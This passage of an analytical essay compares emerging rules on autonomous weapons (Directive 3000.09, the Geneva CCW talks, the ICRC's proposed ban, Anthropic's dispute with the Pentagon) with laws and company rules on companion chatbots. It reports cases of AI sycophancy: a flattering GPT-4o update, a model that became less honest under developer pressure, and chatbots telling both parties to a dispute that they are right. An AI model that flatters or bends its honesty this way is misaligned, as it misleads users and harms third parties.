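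The firmer requirements concern testing. The Pentagon has to show that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that it completes its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must break off the attack or get further instructions from its operator. A drone programmed to strike whatever is beneath it when its signal is jammed should fail that test.

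Under a Pentagon directive, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must do so again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review if the military need is urgent. Congress has since required annual reports on such weapons until the end of 2029, and its defence act for 2026 also requires the Pentagon to report any waiver. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described the 2023 version of the directive as current policy. A bill such as the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act is attractive because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, whereas a statute would bind it until Congress changed the law.

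The directive also covers only weapons, so it seems to exclude Maven, the program that reportedly recommended the school in Minab as a target. An army could comply fully with the directive while its officers spend only 20 seconds approving each name on a machine-generated list.

### "Human judgement and control" in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Under the treaty, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It would have prohibited any autonomous weapon whose effects its users cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires.

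Under the draft, states should also limit the types of target a weapon can attack by itself, as well as the area, duration and number of attacks. They should prevent the weapon from changing its mission significantly without a person, for example by learning as it goes, and be able to deactivate it in time. They should also reduce automation bias "as much as possible". None of these measures requires a person to approve each strike. The chair had asked delegates whether people could exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, and many governments want to allow such indirect control.

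By the last session, which began on 31 August 2026, the phrase had become "control and human judgment". The automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows most clearly why it changed. Israel objected that "human judgment and control", read as one concept, suggests that a person supervises the weapon throughout. It wanted the wording to allow for judgement exercised in designing the weapon, planning the mission and deciding to activate the weapon. Britain said that human mechanisms are only part of the control an armed force needs. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

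Ireland proposed that people should be able to act on their judgement for as long as an autonomous weapon operates. Singapore replied that this contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds. The objection is sound for missile defence, but people have plenty of time to change their minds while a drone searches a town for an hour. A rule could require that people be able to intervene whenever there is time.

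The Red Cross wanted strict measures, but it told the United Nations session that the law does not necessarily require direct human control of the weapon, only control of its effects in a specific attack. It disagreed with Canada about whether the listed measures are compulsory. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations, while the Red Cross considered them a minimum that already left the details open. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional.

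The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, after late changes. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites a Washington Post investigation, based on anonymous sources, which found that the two countries forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026), which describes the same investigation, reports that their diplomats deleted a demand for "predictable and reliable" operation during the final 15 hours.

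Other evidence supports the second claim. In August the ICRC (2026) praised a draft paragraph that required predictability and reliability. Austria complained afterwards of "important paragraphs deleted" at the last minute, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The requirement for human review is harder to trace. The December draft did not explicitly require such review, but it did call for a human to assess the legal obligations, including those raised by the weapon's selection of targets.

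According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the final report still affirms the need for human control and judgement and restricts systems that cannot comply with the law. But Turkey stated for the record at the United Nations that it believes those words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. Austria and Turkey can both accept the text, but they still disagree on most of the same points.

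### The Red Cross's proposed ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to prohibit some autonomous weapons outright, however carefully a commander sets their limits. According to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the ICRC and the UN want to ban weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and weapons that target people. In its August working paper, the ICRC (2026) adds that autonomous weapons should attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and military radars. This would exclude a bridge or a petrol station, which becomes a military objective only through its location or use and may stop being one when the soldiers leave.

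This rule would do more to prevent an attack like the one in Zaporizhzhia than any of the phrases about judgement. The people who programmed that drone chose the area and the types of target, so they could claim to have exercised judgement beforehand, but they could not claim that a petrol station is military by nature. A Harpy that targets air-defence radars could still be lawful under the rule.

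| Text | Person must approve each strike? | Main limits | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No | Testing, senior review, and the time and area the commander intended | Internal US policy |
| December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS | No | Target types, area, duration and number of attacks | None |
| September 2026 report | No | No use of weapons that cannot comply with the law of war | None of its own |
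| Proposal by the ICRC | No | No targeting of people; only objects that are military by nature | Would need a treaty |

The ban on targeting people draws on the claim about authority, because it would apply even to a machine that never mistook a farmer for a fighter. But that claim seems to require a broader ban, since a weapon limited to military objects could still destroy a tank and kill the crew inside. The limit to military objects is easier to defend on grounds of competence. Whether something is a tank does not depend on what it is doing, so a machine has less to judge.

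Pope Leo XIV also asked for a ban before the November conference. *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) quotes his demand for "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" of decisions about life and the use of force. "Informed" sets a stricter requirement than most of the wording in the Geneva texts, because an officer who does not know where a recommendation came from would not meet it.

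### The conference that would not "negotiate"

The treaty's parties met for five days in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work. Halfway through, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots announced in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that 98 states backed binding rules. The figure was the campaign's own count, not a vote, and Jurist describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiations. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states that supported moving to negotiations, so part of the increase may come from the looser description.

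The conference decided by consensus, so the size of a majority mattered little. Løvold (2026) plainly favours a treaty, but *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* gives the most detailed account of how the text shrank. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. On Friday, the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

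States therefore agreed on 21 November that the expert group would "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will decide only afterwards whether it will be legally binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", according to Jurist, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. The ambassador's view has some merit, since the group must now produce an instrument rather than just elements of one, but any single state can still prevent it from becoming law.

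Supporters could also use Article 8 of the convention, under which a state can propose a protocol in writing and a negotiating conference follows if a majority of the parties, at least 65, agree (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). In September, Human Rights Watch counted 70 parties that supported negotiations. States could instead negotiate outside the convention, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. Either route might produce a treaty without Russia or the United States. The treaty would not bind those two countries, but it could influence what their allies buy and which weapons come to be seen as acceptable.

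### Why Russia and the United States object

According to the United Nations transcript, Russia told the September meeting that it saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It holds that the law of war already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that such weapons can reduce the harm war does. It accepts that human control is important, but wants each state to decide what form it takes. In November, according to Jurist, Russia also relied on an earlier paper arguing that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.

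The United States likewise argued in 2024 that the law of war already provides the framework of prohibitions and regulations. With several other states, it submitted draft articles on how the rules apply, but it prefers voluntary norms to a treaty. According to Breaking Defense (2023), it fears that a treaty would hold back useful, even life-saving technology in the countries that obeyed it, and would ignore the dangers of faulty algorithms outside weapons.

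The last part of the American argument is stronger than its critics usually acknowledge. Minab happened because of bad records and staff work, which no rule about autonomous weapons would have caught. The worry about countries that cheat is also reasonable, because an inspector cannot tell from the outside whether a drone's software waits for a person's command, and an update could remove that requirement overnight.

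The argument that existing law is enough is weaker. The delegations in Geneva all agree that an attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians, but they disagree about what that requires of someone who launches a weapon hours before it selects a target, and the general rule does not settle this. If a treaty merely restated the law, as Russia implies, signing it would demand little new of states that already obey the law. Specific limits, such as a ban on targeting people, would restrict them more, and a government that objects to those limits should defend the weapons they would prohibit.

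### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In the United States, the most public dispute over these limits has been over a contract. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites news reports that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude, inside Maven, for intelligence assessments, strike planning and war games during the war against Iran. Anthropic had accepted such work but refused to license its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons.

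CIGI reports that Anthropic insisted on restricting the use of its models in autonomous weapons until the models could meet a standard of performance. Its objection was about competence, so a good enough model would resolve it, but would not resolve Leo XIV's objection. The Pentagon refused any restrictions from a supplier and wanted to use the model for every lawful purpose. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass review, so Anthropic was asking for more than American policy requires.

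The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts the use of a company's products in military work. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

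An elected government has a better claim than a software company to decide how a country fights, and a commander needs to know that a tool will not stop working because its maker disapproves of the mission. But a company that believes its product will kill the wrong people has good reason not to sell it for that use, just as a drug maker should not sell a medicine for a disease the medicine cannot treat. The security argument also applies broadly, since any supplier that updates its models can influence them.

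Both rulings concerned what the government may do to a supplier that refuses, not whether a machine may choose whom to kill. A contract is a weak way to enforce a rule on that question, because the Pentagon can use its other AI suppliers instead.

### What the public accepts

The governments that resist a treaty are not clearly defying public opinion. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online in January 2026, with 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. They rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

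Three of the uses involved no lethal force: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average and the autonomous defence system lowest. But the system's average rating was below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89.

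Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether people objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions. Those who did were hardly less supportive of military AI as a whole (an association of −0.02, where 0 means no relationship) and somewhat less supportive of the autonomous system alone (−0.17). Belief that AI benefits society was much more strongly associated with support, at 0.63 for military AI as a whole and 0.74 for the autonomous system. People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive. They may think their own army needs a technology this dangerous, but the survey cannot show this.

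Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, so the average Chinese and German respondents differed far less than two individual Germans might. The result is good evidence that most people do not reject military AI as such. It is weaker evidence about support for weapons like the Zaporizhzhia drone, because Ipsos asked about a defensive system that attacks "enemy units" and did not mention civilians. Ipsos also finished the survey before the war against Iran began, and nobody in Ukraine or Russia took part.

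Like Anthropic, the public seems to draw the line roughly at machines that kill without human supervision. People gave higher ratings to software that identifies targets for a person to approve, although experiments on such approval offer little reassurance.

### Laws on companion chatbots

Chatbots have received less diplomatic attention than autonomous weapons, but more binding law covers them. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, defined as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. If a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, its operator must make clear that it is not. The operator must also have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. An operator that knows a user is a minor must remind them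 at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York has a similar law that requires operators to disclose periodically that the chatbot is not human and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

Neither law prohibits flattery. A chatbot could tell the man that he was right about his brother, and tell the brother the same, without breaking either law. A notice that the chatbot is an AI is also unlikely to help him much, since flattery swayed the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments even when they believed it came from an AI. He would know what he was talking to but could still be wrong about how much its agreement is worth.

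State attorneys general have addressed sycophancy more directly. In December 2025, dozens of them wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for safety tests before release, audits by outsiders who could publish their findings without the company's approval, and notices to users who had received such harmful answers, much as companies report data breaches. In the letter, they warned that these outputs might already violate state laws. The request for audits is the most useful, because a user sees only his own conversations and cannot tell whether the chatbot would also have agreed with someone on the other side of a dispute.

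China's internet regulator went further in a draft published the same month, which would require a human to take over the conversation if a user explicitly mentioned suicide. This would put a human fully in the loop, but only in emergencies.

### What companies tell their models

Companies have written rules for cases that the laws leave out. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company's models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the October 2026 edition, which is built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness, the foundation, means that models should serve what people value, within limits set by OpenAI. A person's instructions are ordinarily the best sign of what they value.

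For the man with the brother, these values could conflict. He asked whether he was right, and he hopes to hear yes. A model that treated this hope as his intent would flatter him. Answering his question honestly fits the stated values better, because honesty is one of them and a person cannot exercise much agency based on a false report. OpenAI also removed much of its detailed style guidance because it believes more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It is therefore asking the model for something like the ability that Kant thought no rule could replace.

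Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, is stricter about honesty than most people are. Claude should not tell even white lies, and should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". It should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, avoid sycophancy, and not encourage reliance that a person would reject on reflection. Relying on Claude for working code is fine for someone who doesn't want to learn programming. But if someone has said that he wants to become better at handling his family, a ready-made verdict may not be what he needs.

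A company's models don't always follow its rules. OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before the company released its flattering update to GPT-4o. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 became less honest under pressure from a developer's instructions. Users can't sue merely because a model breaks either company's rules, and each company can revise its rules whenever it likes. Publishing the rules is still useful because outsiders can then test whether a model behaves as its maker promised.

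Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. An officer using a military model should therefore not assume that the public promise of honesty applies to it.

### Why weapons and chatbots get different rules

The simplest explanation is that a weapon harms someone who had no say in its use, while a chatbot user can stop using it. Civilian law supports this explanation. Under the European Union's data protection regulation, people have a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a purely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This rule can cover a bank's refusal of a loan, but it does not cover a chatbot's opinion about a quarrel. Legislators thus ask for human judgement in civilian life when a machine makes a serious decision about someone, and a weapon's decision to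 kill is more serious than any of these.

Human approval would also be poorly suited to preventing chatbot flattery. A company would have to employ people to read hundreds of millions of private conversations and decide whether the user was in the right in each one. Few users would want that. Governments would struggle to define the offence because they would need an official view of who was right, and in the United States such a law would probably be challenged on free speech grounds. A law requiring an on-screen notice would be easier to enforce, since a court can easily check whether the notice appeared.

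These are good reasons not to copy the rules for weapons, but they do not show that disclosure is enough. The user can ignore the answer, but flattery makes him less inclined to, and his brother never agreed to the conversation. Legislators could require companies to test models with both sides of the same conflict and publish how often the models tell both people they did nothing wrong. Legislators would not have to decide who was right in any particular quarrel.

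The rules for weapons and chatbots are also more alike than their wording suggests. Diplomats speak of human control over weapons, but the measures they have discussed are mostly testing, training, limits and a way to switch the machine off, which are similar to the safeguards for chatbots. SB 243 lets a grieving family in California sue a chatbot company, a right the Geneva report does not give a family in Zaporizhzhia.

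Neither set of rules covers a sycophantic model that advises a commander. Directive 3000.09 and the Geneva texts do not apply because the model is not a weapon, and it hardly fits California's definition of a companion. The law of war still governs any attack the commander orders on the model's advice, but none of these rules requires anyone to check whether that advice depended on what the commander hoped to hear.
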